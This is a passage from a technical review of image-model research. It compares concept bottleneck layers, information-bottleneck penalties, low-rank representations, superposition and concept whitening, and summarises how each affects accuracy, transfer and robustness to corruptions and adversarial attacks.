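Rao and colleagues showed 22 people the images from ImageNet, Places365 and CC3M that most strongly activated 15 of the SAE channels. Respondents found the SAE channels more consistent than CLIP's original ones, but much less so when the dictionary vector was far from the embedding of the channel's name. On SUNAttributes, a scene dataset with 102 labelled attributes, the named channels matched the labels with a Jaccard index of 18.3%. Comparing the image directly with the attribute's text gave 22.0%.

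The vocabulary causes some of the wrong names. Two channels responded to different kinds of bridge, and both got the name "bridges". When Rao and colleagues removed that word, the channels' names became "prague" and "lisbon". The channels still responded to the same images, so the final layer would have been just as accurate.

Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues (2025) repeated Rao and colleagues' work in *Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models*. They confirmed the core ideas, but to a lesser extent than first reported, because many active channels did not match their assigned names. To fix this, they added a training step that pulls each dictionary vector towards the embedding of its name. This made the concepts significantly easier to interpret in a user study but slightly lowered accuracy.

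Even after this step, the average cosine similarity between a dictionary vector and its name was only about 0.54, an angle of 57°. Byrman and colleagues also used less data than the original study. Only about 68% of the CC3M image links still worked by February 2025, and they used one in ten Places365 files to save computing time. This may explain some of the differences from the original results.

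### Frozen channels on a newer backbone

The CLIP backbones in these experiments are several generations old. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) repeats the fixed-channel test on DINOv3, a recent backbone trained on unlabeled images. It groups the channels into blocks that become active together and trains them on ImageNet features. It then freezes the backbone and the channels and fits linear layers for three tasks.

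The channels did better than the raw features on ImageNet classification, but they had already been trained on ImageNet images. Only segmentation of ADE20k scenes and depth estimation for the indoor images of NYUv2 tested reuse. On both tasks, the channels came close to the raw features but did not surpass them.

Other recent work adapts the concepts to each dataset. *AnyBottle* (2026) starts from a shared SAE and fine-tunes a separate copy for every dataset, so it is method reuse. It also compares its selected concepts with a linear probe on all the SAE channels, a useful control that separates the loss caused by narrowing the layer from any loss in the SAE itself. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues for deriving concepts from the backbone because concepts from people or language models may miss the variation in a particular dataset or be hard for the image encoder to distinguish.

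Rao and colleagues and *Structuring Sparsity* both reused their frozen channels on everyday photographs, much like the ones that supplied the concepts. Neither tested them on satellite images, medical scans or close-up textures, so the results provide little evidence about more distant datasets.

### Concepts borrowed from other data

The post-hoc CBMs of Yuksekgonul and colleagues learn their concepts from separate collections of images and then fit a class predictor on the target dataset. Their 170 general visual concepts were not chosen for CIFAR-100, so using them there is close to reusing a fixed set of channels. Doing so lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 52.0%. With the 8,192 channels of Rao and colleagues, accuracy on the same dataset fell from 70.3% to 67.5%. The number of channels is an obvious explanation for the difference, but the two lists also contain different concepts.

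On skin lesions, a bottleneck of eight clinical concepts taken from other images nearly matched the original network. The concepts were chosen with skin disease in mind, so this is evidence that the method can be reused with concepts suited to the task. *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) broadly confirmed that these models largely preserve performance and do not need labelled concepts. It could not confirm that users can improve a model by editing its concept weights.

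*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) found that concepts borrowed from a separate labelled dataset are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. If a network recognises a bedroom more reliably than a pillow, its prediction of "bedroom" probably doesn't depend on first detecting the pillow.

Tapli and colleagues report more recent figures for method reuse. For each dataset, they combined their non-linear concept predictor with a concept list that an earlier project had used GPT-3 to generate from the class names. On their 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best bottleneck on each of three recent backbones scored within 0.5 points of the probe. On an older ResNet-50, one version of the model scored 85.5% and the probe scored 91.3%. The same version lost far more on Places365, where it scored 35.4% and the probe scored 47.3%. Rao and colleagues'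 wide layer lost nothing on that dataset, but it used a different backbone.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to check a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 most active concepts, convert their values into proportions and compute the entropy. The entropy is highest, at ln(100) or about 4.61, when all 100 concepts are equally active, and lower when a few are much more active than the rest. The table gives the averages for a relevant list, a list of terms from Roman law and a list of random letter strings.

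| Concept list | ImageNet subset | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The relevant list stands out clearly on the ImageNet subset and Places365, but only slightly on CUB, where it consists of the dataset's own bird attributes. Since those attributes are certainly relevant to birds, the poor score more likely means that the image encoder cannot detect them well. The check therefore measures the list and the encoder together. The loss on Places365 was also still 12 points, despite a low score there.

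### Learning from a few labelled images

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues introduced LaBo, a common reference point for bottlenecks built from text, in *Language in a Bottle* (2023). A language model supplies concepts for each class, and CLIP scores each image against them. At the default of 50 concepts per class, the 200 species of CUB need 10,000. Because the concepts depend on the class names, a new set of classes needs a new list. LaBo therefore tests reuse of the method rather than of a particular concept list, even when few images are labelled.

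When trained on all the training images, LaBo is about as accurate as a linear probe on a strong backbone and somewhat less accurate on weaker ones. Rao and colleagues list ImageNet accuracies of 84.0% for LaBo and 83.9% for the probe with CLIP's ViT-L/14, and 68.9% for LaBo and 73.3% for the probe with ResNet-50. On CIFAR-100, LaBo is 1.5 points behind the probe with ViT-L/14 and 1.2 points behind with ResNet-50.

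The comparison is different with one labelled image per class. On CIFAR-100, a linear layer on 1,024 features would have to learn 102,400 weights from 100 images. Text can supply much of the missing information. CLIP's ViT-L/14 classifies 77.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly with no labelled images, by comparing each image with the class names. A model whose concepts describe the classes starts with similar information, which an ordinary linear probe lacks.

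A lead over the probe at one image per class would therefore show that the text is useful, but not that the channels generalise. A fairer baseline would initialise its class weights with the text embeddings of the class names, so that both models had comparable information before training. The choice of concepts also matters. The method in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) beat LaBo with the same number of concepts, both in few-shot learning and with all the training images.

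### Random words in place of attributes

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the concepts have to mean anything. They replaced GPT-3's bird attributes with random phrases of one to five English words, scored every CUB photograph against them with CLIP and trained a linear layer on the scores. With 512 phrases, this classifier was as accurate as one using the attributes. Using 256 phrases made little difference, but with 64 its accuracy fell sharply.

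The CLIP backbone they used also has 512 features, so Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument about random projections applies here. If the text embeddings of the phrases span all 512 dimensions, a linear layer can recover the image's features from the concept values and match any linear probe, whatever the phrases mean. Yan and colleagues suspect that random words work because their embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other. Linear independence is enough in principle, but a linear layer is much harder to train if the embeddings are almost identical.

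A further test by Yan and colleagues supports this explanation. They built phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" from random colours. The embeddings of these phrases lie close together, so even a large number of them leaves out information, and at large K the phrases did worse than random words. At small K they did better, presumably because the few directions they cover are relevant to birds.

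Accuracy in a wide layer therefore comes from its width, but in a narrow layer it depends heavily on which directions are chosen, as the following accuracies on CUB show. Yan and colleagues used the species labels to search for the best attributes.

| Concept values | 8 concepts | 16 | 32 | 312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 attributes, chosen by search | 31.7% | 48.6% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3 attributes, sampled at random | 7.0% | 26.0% | 40.6% | – |
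| CUB attributes, scored by CLIP | 12.6% | 26.4% | 28.7% | 52.6% |
| CUB attributes, labelled by people | 3.8% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 43.4% |

The search reached 60.3% with 32 attributes and only 64.1% with 400. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* puts the number of concepts people can practically use at 32 or fewer, so the 32-attribute list is one of the few accurate ones that a person could read in full.

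But these results do not show that the chosen attributes work because of their meaning. The search selects whichever attributes separate the species, and it scored almost 20 points higher than random sampling from the same pool, which gave 40.6%. The source of the attributes hardly mattered. When Yan and colleagues searched among attributes that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet classes, 32 of them still gave 60.4% on the birds.

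The bottom two rows support the same conclusion. A bottleneck using all 312 CUB attributes was more accurate with CLIP's scores than with human labels. Yet Panousis and Marcos found that CLIP detects these attributes hardly better than chance, so its scores must leak other information about the species.

### What a fixed concept list cannot express

A narrow layer can work on one dataset and fail on the next because it may discard feature directions that only the new dataset needs. A linear probe for the 200 species in CUB depends only on the differences between their scores, so it uses at most 199 directions among the 512 features. A layer of 199 well-chosen channels could therefore match the probe's predictions exactly on CUB while discarding the other 313 directions. If the classes of a new dataset differed only along those 313, the layer would give them identical values, and no new final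 layer could tell them apart.

CUB includes the common tern, whose summer bill is red with a black tip, and the Arctic tern, whose summer bill is entirely red. Suppose a general concept list consists of five yes-or-no concepts: "bird", "gull", "beach", "white" and "red". Both species get a yes for all five, so if the species are equally common, the final layer can tell them apart with at most 50% accuracy, however many labelled photographs it is trained on. To distinguish them, the list needs a concept for the tip of the bill.

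Rao and colleagues report this kind of gap in their own channels. They found no very fine concepts, such as the parts of a bird, among thousands of channels. When they cut a Waterbirds classifier down to five channels per class, the bird-related channels were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks". They expect a larger SAE trained on far more images to find finer concepts.

With graded channels, leakage can hide a missing concept. If a black tip slightly lowers the "red" value, the final layer can use that difference to tell the two terns apart. A user who saw "red" marked as present for both birds couldn't tell why the model gave different answers.

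## Narrowing a layer without giving its channels meanings

A layer can have few channels without any of them standing for a concept. Koh and colleagues' standard bird model had such a layer. The layer didn't reduce accuracy much on ordinary photographs, but it didn't protect the model from misleading backgrounds either.

A layer with few channels can still pass on a lot of information. A single noise-free channel could hold the values 0.37 and 0.52 as 0.3752, and later layers could in principle recover both. A one-hot layer has a strictly limited capacity because it can output only a few codes, but a layer of real numbers needs noise to limit its capacity. Several teams have built layers with this kind of noise to make networks more robust.

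### What a bottleneck can and cannot add

The data-processing inequality sets an upper limit on what any bottleneck can achieve. Let Y be the class, X the image and Z a representation computed from the image alone. Then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

so Z cannot contain more information about the class than the image does. Even the best possible predictor that uses Z can therefore be no more accurate than the best possible predictor that uses the image.

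Training rarely produces the best possible predictor, so adding a bottleneck can improve the result. In the earlier example of two bird species, the model that used only wing colour did better after the shift than the unrestricted one. The best possible rule for the shifted images would have done equally well by ignoring the background. The bottleneck helped by keeping the trained model from relying on the background, even though it added no information.

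The inequality also does not determine how much an attacker must change an image to change Z. Two layers can carry the same information about the class even if one reacts far more strongly to small pixel changes.

### Limiting capacity with noise

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues introduced the variational information bottleneck (VIB) in 2017. For each image, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every channel, then draws the channel's value at random from that normal distribution. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, write the training objective as the average of

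−log q(y | z) + β log( p(z | x) / q(z) ).

The first term is the ordinary class loss, computed from the noisy values. The second measures how far the distribution of the channel values for this image, p(z | x), is from a fixed distribution q(z) that is the same for all images. On average, the second term is at least as large as I(X; Z), so minimising it limits how much information about the image the layer can carry.

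If q(z) is a standard normal distribution, a channel with mean μ and standard deviation σ has an average penalty of

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A channel with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 incurs no penalty, because its value is random noise drawn from the same distribution for every image. A channel with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 carries a clear signal and incurs a penalty of 3.8. The loss multiplies this penalty by the weight β, so at β = 0.01 the channel adds only 0.038. A larger β forces the network to leave more channels noisy.

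The VIB penalty also counts information that the classifier needs. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, replaces q(z) with q(z | y), a distribution that depends on the class. The penalty of this conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) then limits

I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z),

which is the information about the image beyond its class. With ten equally common classes, the label carries ln(10), or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits), and ideally the layer would carry exactly that amount. The penalty has the weight e^(−ρ), so a lower ρ means stronger compression. The weight is 1 at ρ = 0 and 0.007 at ρ = 5.

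Fischer and Alemi (2020) use a particularly simple version in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*. They add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each output of the encoder f during training but not testing. The penalty is then, on average, half the squared distance between f(x) and a learned mean for the image's class. The Minimal CBM of Almudévar and colleagues applies a similar penalty, using concept labels instead of the class. CEB does not require a narrow layer, and the ResNet-50 version keeps all 2,048 channels of the original network.

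### Claims of robustness without adversarial training

Fischer trained otherwise identical models on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image against the ordinary network and on 35.8% of images against the CEB model at ρ = 0. Models with stronger compression were also more robust to PGD.

On CIFAR-10, Fischer and Alemi tested two versions of PGD, one that limits the change to each pixel and one that limits the overall length of the perturbation. The ordinary network's accuracy was 8% under the per-pixel limit and 66% under the overall limit. CEB models exceeded 80% under the overall limit. Under the per-pixel limit, many of them outperformed an adversarially trained network, even though that network had trained on this kind of attack. On unaltered images, the CEB models' accuracy was between 93.9% and 95.1%, compared with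 94.4% for the ordinary network and 87.3% for the adversarially trained one.

These CIFAR-10 models had no batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's outputs. Similar CEB models that did have it rarely exceeded 10% accuracy under the per-pixel attack, so the penalty alone did not produce the high scores. Network size also mattered. On ImageNet, CEB raised a ResNet-152's accuracy under targeted attacks from 0.09% to 17.09%, but almost all the ResNet-50 models stayed below 1%.

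Fischer and Alemi also report better accuracy on ordinary distribution shifts, including ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a model trained at ρ = 0 had an error score of 52.0, compared with 61.2 at ρ = 5, on a scale that sets an older reference network's error at 100.

### The retest under stronger attacks

Korshunova, Alemi and colleagues trained new VIB and CEB models and found that earlier attacks had made such models look more robust than they were. One sign of this came from a single-step attack that could change every pixel by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. Under an attack that large, no classifier should do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on ten digits. The VIB models scored well above 10%, so following their gradients had evidently not led to the damaging images.

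PGD begins at a random point near the original image, and its result may depend on that point. If each start has a 10% chance of fooling the model, one start leaves 90% of the images correctly classified, while 50 independent starts leave only 0.5%. Adding restarts reduced the accuracy of the VIB digit models to zero when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a limit of 0.1, the VIB models were less robust than the ordinary network against the attack with restarts.

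On CIFAR-10, the usual single-start attack was so unreliable that some undefended networks scored higher than the 45.8% of an adversarially trained one. Korshunova and colleagues then combined several stronger attacks, which could change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels. Under these attacks, the undefended networks scored 0%, while the CEB models varied widely between random seeds and reached 15.8% at best. For the best CEB model, the loss was almost flat in places around the images they examined, which gives a gradient attack little slope to follow.

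Fischer had checked for gradient masking by creating adversarial images against other models and testing them on the CEB model. These images were less effective than direct attacks, which he took as evidence against masking. But images designed to fool another model may miss the CEB model's weaknesses, so the check cannot rule masking out.

Korshunova and colleagues conclude that an information bottleneck alone is not a strong defence, and they consider it unresolved whether it is any better than no defence. They used smaller networks than Fischer and Alemi and did not retest the ImageNet models. Their criticism does not apply to the corruption results, because blurring or darkening an image does not depend on gradients.

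A small experiment in the same paper suggests why compression may fail to select robust features. The sign of one number, x₁, always gives the class, and x₁ ranges from −10 to 10. The sign of a second number, x₂, gives the right class 90% of the time, but x₂ stays between −1 and 1. A model needs only one bit, the sign of x₁, and an attacker would usually have to change x₁ a lot to flip it. The VIB classifier still relied partly on x₂, so adding or subtracting 1 there could mislead it. The penalty depends on how many bits the model stores, regardless of how easily an attacker can flip them.

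Korshunova and colleagues suggest combining information bottlenecks with adversarial training. *IB-RAR* (2023) reports that a related penalty improves the robustness of several adversarial training methods. The bottleneck could therefore supplement adversarial training, which already works as a defence.

### Low-rank representations

A layer can also keep all its channels but use only a few independent directions among them. Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, encourage this with a temporary branch attached to the layer during training. The branch multiplies the layer's activations a by a matrix W of low rank, and the added loss is

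‖Wᵀ(a + b) − (a + b)‖²,

where b is a learned offset. The loss is small only if the activations lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A second term keeps the length of a near 1, since the network could otherwise satisfy the first by shrinking everything to zero.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD. Direct attacks use the network's own gradients, unlike black-box attacks. The ResNet-18 has the extra loss at two layers and the ResNet-50 at one.

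| Network | Pixel limit (levels) | Ordinary training, direct attack | Low-rank training, direct attack | Low-rank training, black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 26.7% | 37.6% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 20 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was nearly the same with and without the low-rank loss. The black-box results cast doubt on the very large apparent improvement for ResNet-50. An attacker who knows the network can also use the black-box images, so a well-designed direct attack should do at least as much damage. But at the larger size, accuracy was 76.6% under the direct attack and only 20.6% under the black-box attack. The direct attack must have missed many harmful perturbations, probably because of gradient masking.

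The ResNet-18 results do not have this problem, but they show a much smaller improvement. They still come from one type of attack, and the undefended CIFAR-10 networks of Korshunova and colleagues scored zero under stronger attacks. Low rank also may not explain the ResNet-50 gain, because the last layer of the ordinary ResNet-50 already had an effective rank of only about ten.

### Superposition and interference

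The opposite expectation, that narrowing makes a network easier to attack, comes from research on superposition. A layer with m channels has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. If it stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, and activating one feature changes the readings of others. This is superposition. Let vᵢ be the unit vector for feature i and aᵢ its strength. The layer holds the sum of all aᵢvᵢ, and the reading of feature j is

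aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum on the right is the interference.

Two channels can represent three features as unit vectors 120° apart. The dot product of any two of these vectors is cos 120° = −0.5, so activating one feature at strength 1 lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5. This is harmless if only one feature is active at a time, because a later layer can treat negative readings as zero.

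Suppose a feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5, and an image contains only the first feature, at strength 0.8. An attacker adds 0.35 of each of the other two. The first reading falls to 0.8 − 0.175 − 0.175 = 0.45, so the network no longer detects the feature, although its strength has not changed. The other two readings are −0.225. With three channels at right angles, the first reading would have stayed at 0.8.

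The first reading responds to the three strengths with weights 1, −0.5 and −0.5, a vector of length √1.5, or about 1.22. A change of a given length in the strengths can therefore move the reading 22% further than if the features did not overlap. For k features spread evenly over m channels, sensitivity rises by a factor of √(k/m), which is about 2.24 for 100 features in 20 channels.

A network that only picks the largest reading would still be safe with three features. Each reading equals 1.5 times the feature's strength minus half the total, so the strongest feature always has the largest reading. The network is less safe with four features arranged as two opposite pairs in two channels. The readings of the first two features are then a₁ − a₃ and a₂ − a₄. With a₁ = 0.6, a₂ = 0.5 and the others at zero, the network picks the first feature. If the attacker raises a₃ to 0.2, the first reading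 falls to 0.4 and the network picks the second feature, even though the first is still the strongest in the input.

### Superposition in toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested this link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Their small networks compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct it. The rarer the features are, the more of them the network stores, because two overlapping features seldom appear together. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

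Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, reproduced the result with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Using the original type of attack, they found a correlation of about 0.99 between vulnerability and the number of features stored per hidden unit. A gradient attack gave the same trend, with one dip where the features formed opposite pairs.

They then tested the reverse by training the toy networks on attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per hidden unit. Some were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number.

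In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used a toy classifier on inputs whose true class they could recompute after every attack. The table gives the classifier's robust accuracy for different ratios of classes k to channels m.

| Channels (m) | k/m = 1 | k/m = 2 | k/m = 3 | k/m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
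| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

With equal numbers of classes and channels, none of 1,000 attacks changed the prediction without also changing the true class. Robust accuracy fell steeply as the classes became more crowded. Part of this fall may come from the task itself, since a network with eight classes has more possible wrong answers than one with two. Still, the PGD perturbations closely matched the direction that the interference formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

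### Evidence from vision models

Superposition is hard to measure in real networks because nobody knows the full list of features, so Gorton and Lewis used an indirect sign. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet and found smaller reconstruction errors for models with more adversarial training, which suggests less superposition. Attacks also activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 on clean images to 351 under PGD.

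The researchers could not change superposition directly in these networks, so the experiment doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. Adversarial training may have made the networks ignore fragile details, leaving the autoencoder with fewer features to reconstruct. In that case, the robustness could come as much from losing those features as from having more room for the rest.

Stevinson and colleagues did control the width. They placed a linear bottleneck just before the class scores of a vision transformer and trained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They used interference, the average overlap between the weight vectors of the different classes, to predict which other classes an attack would make more or less likely. In one example, an attack that changed the model's prediction from truck to car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

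The table shows results for PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to two brightness levels. The survival column, calculated from the two accuracies before it, gives the share of correct predictions that remained correct under attack.

| Channels | Interference | Correlation, predicted and actual effects | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Survival | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
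| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15.3% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15.5% | 77.2% |

In the narrow networks, interference predicts the side effects of an attack very well, but not how often attacks succeed. Interference is five times as high at two channels as at ten, yet accuracy under attack is only 2.3 points lower, and a slightly larger share of the correct predictions survives the attack. Stevinson and colleagues take the low accuracy at every width as evidence that reduced capacity doesn't cause the weakness. The same numbers are also evidence against the idea that narrowing this layer makes the whole classifier much easier to fool. The earlier layers may already be so vulnerable that the extra interference makes little difference.

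The transformer's ordinary accuracy also fell by more than 30 points, which complicates the comparison. A ResNet-50 would be a better test, because its accuracy fell only from 97.2% with ten channels to 94.5% with two. But Stevinson and colleagues report only the interference and the correlation for that network, not its accuracy under attack.

Interference can also arise without a narrow layer. When they increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, the transformer's effective dimension fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They suggest that regularisers that lower the rank can increase this kind of vulnerability, whereas Sanyal and colleagues reported that lower rank made networks more robust. Rank alone doesn't determine robustness, because two layers of equal rank can arrange their features differently. Suppose an attack moves a two-channel layer's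 activations from class vector (1, 0) towards (0, 1). A third class's score stays the same if its vector is (1, 1)/√2, but falls if its vector is (1, −1)/√2.

### Dropping features and packing them

Suppose a layer with six channels stores six features at right angles, and a designer narrows it to four channels. The network can drop two features and keep the other four at right angles, so none of the remaining readings becomes more sensitive. Dropping fragile or spurious features makes the network more robust, while dropping reliable ones only reduces accuracy. The network can instead pack all six features into the four channels, which keeps more information but makes each reading about 22% more sensitive if the features are evenly spread. The same narrowing could therefore make a network more or less robust, depending on which features it keeps and how it stores them.

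In the toy networks, the data determine whether a narrow layer drops features or packs them together. When every feature is present in every input, a network with 20 hidden units does not use superposition and leaves out most of the 100 features. When features are rare, it packs many more of them into the same 20 units. Many visual features are rare, so a narrow layer in a vision model may well pack them unless something in its training discourages this. The VIB and CEB penalties discourage it by increasing the loss when the layer keeps extra information, but they don't specifically target fragile features.

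Architecture seems to matter too. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) added a function that suppresses interference to several small networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by almost 50% in designs based on MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by only about 1% in one based on ConvNeXt. The MobileNet designs apparently depend on overlapping features for their ordinary accuracy. Hollard and colleagues did not attack any of the networks.

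Labeling a channel with a concept does not stop the network from packing other features into it either. A black-wing channel that also responds to water stores two features, so an attacker can change its value without altering the wing. Only a monosemantic channel, one that responds to a single feature, would avoid this. To find out whether narrowing helps or harms a particular vision model, researchers would have to measure both which features the layer still carries and how many images the model still classifies correctly under a strong attack. Stevinson and colleagues varied the width but kept all ten classes, which made packing almost unavoidable. Gorton and Lewis estimated the superposition in their vision models but did not vary the width.

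## Making channels selective without narrowing the layer

A layer can become easier to interpret without losing channels if each channel responds to fewer things. Comparing such a layer with an ordinary one of the same width shows the effect of alignment separately from the effect of narrowing the layer.

### Rotating a layer's channels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how well channels align with labelled concepts in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which they had trained to classify scenes. Their method marks the positions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5% and compares them with the labelled regions of 1,197 concepts. A channel counts as a detector for the concept it matches best if the intersection over union exceeds 0.04. Human raters agreed on a meaning for 194 of the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer. *Interpreting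 Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports that 114 of these channels responded to whole objects and only 16 to parts.

Bau and colleagues then multiplied the layer's 256 channel values by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new channel was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations destroyed fewer detectors. The original channels were therefore unusually well aligned with concepts, and a random direction in the same space would rarely match one.

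The rotation did not affect what the network could do. Let f(x) be the layer's output for image x and g the rest of the network. If g′ first reverses the rotation and then applies g, the result is

g′(Qf(x)) = g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)),

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The two networks give the same output for every possible image, including blurred, shifted and attacked ones. Their gradients with respect to the image are also the same, so a gradient attack finds the same perturbations. Transfer accuracy does not change either, since a linear classifier with weights W on the original channels has an exact counterpart, WQᵀ, on the rotated ones.

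Alignment alone therefore has no effect on accuracy, robustness or transfer. It can only affect them in combination with something else:

- The layer may discard information. If it keeps only its largest channel values, for example, the choice of axes determines what is lost.
- A nonlinear step may follow the rotation. Suppose a wheel gives the channel values (1, 0) and a window gives (0, 1). Rotating by 45° turns the window into (−0.71, 0.71), and a ReLU then sets the negative value to zero, leaving (0, 0.71). A wheel and a window at half strength, (0.5, 0.5), also end up as (0, 0.71), so later layers can't tell the two pictures apart.
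- Training may change the features. A loss that rewards aligned channels also adjusts the earlier layers, and the result may be a different network rather than a rotated copy of the old one.

The argument applies to class predictions, but not to measurements of single channels. Sinha and colleagues score their erasure attack by counting changes in named concepts, so its success rate depends on the axes even when the predicted classes do not.

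### Concept whitening

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, build a learned rotation into the network. Their module replaces a batch normalisation layer and computes

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ),

where z holds the layer's channel values and μ their averages. The matrix W "whitens" the channels, which makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. The rotation Q then gives images of concept j the highest possible average value on channel j. The layer keeps all its channels, but only a few receive a concept. In the main accuracy tests there were three at a time, drawn from 80 types of object.

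Most training steps adjust the other layers to classify scenes while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, one step adjusts Q on the concept images while everything else stays fixed. The concept images therefore never train the backbone directly. They can affect the scene predictions only because a ReLU usually follows the module and because the other layers then adapt to the new axes. Whitening and rotation discard no information, as long as no channel is an exact combination of the others.

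Accuracy on Places365 stayed within one percentage point of the original for all four networks tested. A ResNet-18 lost the most, falling from 54.5% to 53.9%, while a ResNet-50 improved from 54.7% to 54.9%. The modified networks started from the original weights and trained for one more epoch. These scores come from ordinary validation images, so they do not measure robustness to distribution shift or adversarial attack.

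Whitening might affect robustness even without any concepts. Suppose two channels each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.98. The direction in which they differ has a variance of only 0.02, so whitening magnifies a perturbation in that direction by 1/√0.02, or about 7 times, although later layers can learn smaller weights to compensate. A robustness test of concept whitening would therefore need a control network with whitening but a random rotation.

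The average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was about 0.74 in an ordinary network and 0.05 with the module. Rotating a space doesn't change cosine similarities, so most of this improvement also seems to come from centring and whitening the features rather than from the rotation that aligns them.

The concept names can also be misleading when the module sits early in the network. In the second layer, the "airplane" channel responded mainly to white or grey objects on a blue background. A picture of a blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in that layer, and the order reversed only in deeper layers.

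### Raising and lowering class selectivity

Concept whitening gives only a few channels a meaning. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the selectivity of every channel in every convolutional layer. They define a channel's class selectivity as

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. A channel that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The index is 0 if all classes activate the channel equally and 1 if only one class does. Training minimises

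L_class − α · (average SI),

so a positive α makes channels more selective and a negative α makes them less so. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for most settings.

Reducing selectivity lowered accuracy on ordinary images only slightly and sometimes raised it. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, setting α to −1 reduced a ResNet-18's average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 lost about two percentage points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest positive α, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy was about 25%.

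The rotation argument suggests that a network could easily satisfy this loss without really changing, by mixing its selective channels together and letting the next layer separate them again. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this with a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Networks trained with a negative α differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so training had changed the features and not just their axes. The most selective linear combinations of channels that Leavitt and Morcos could find also became less selective, except in the last two convolutional layers, where some of the selectivity may have remained in mixed form.

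### Opposite effects on corruption and attack

In a second paper, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested such networks on perturbed images. With α = −2, the ResNet-18 classified 17% of corrupted Tiny ImageNet images correctly, compared with 13.5% for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was higher on all 15 types of corruption. A ResNet-50 improved on 14 of the 15, and the ResNet-20 improved on 14 of the 19 types available for CIFAR-10. Raising selectivity either made no difference or lowered accuracy.

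Under adversarial attack, the order reversed once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh the differences in ordinary accuracy, and the more selective networks classified more images correctly. This held for both a single-step gradient attack and PGD, although the most selective ResNet-20 models fit the pattern less well.

The relation also held in the other direction, from robustness training to selectivity. AugMix, which alters training images in many random ways to improve robustness to corruption, made channels less selective. Adversarial training made them more selective, once Leavitt and Morcos excluded channels that never became active. Neither kind of regularisation made a difference on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong.

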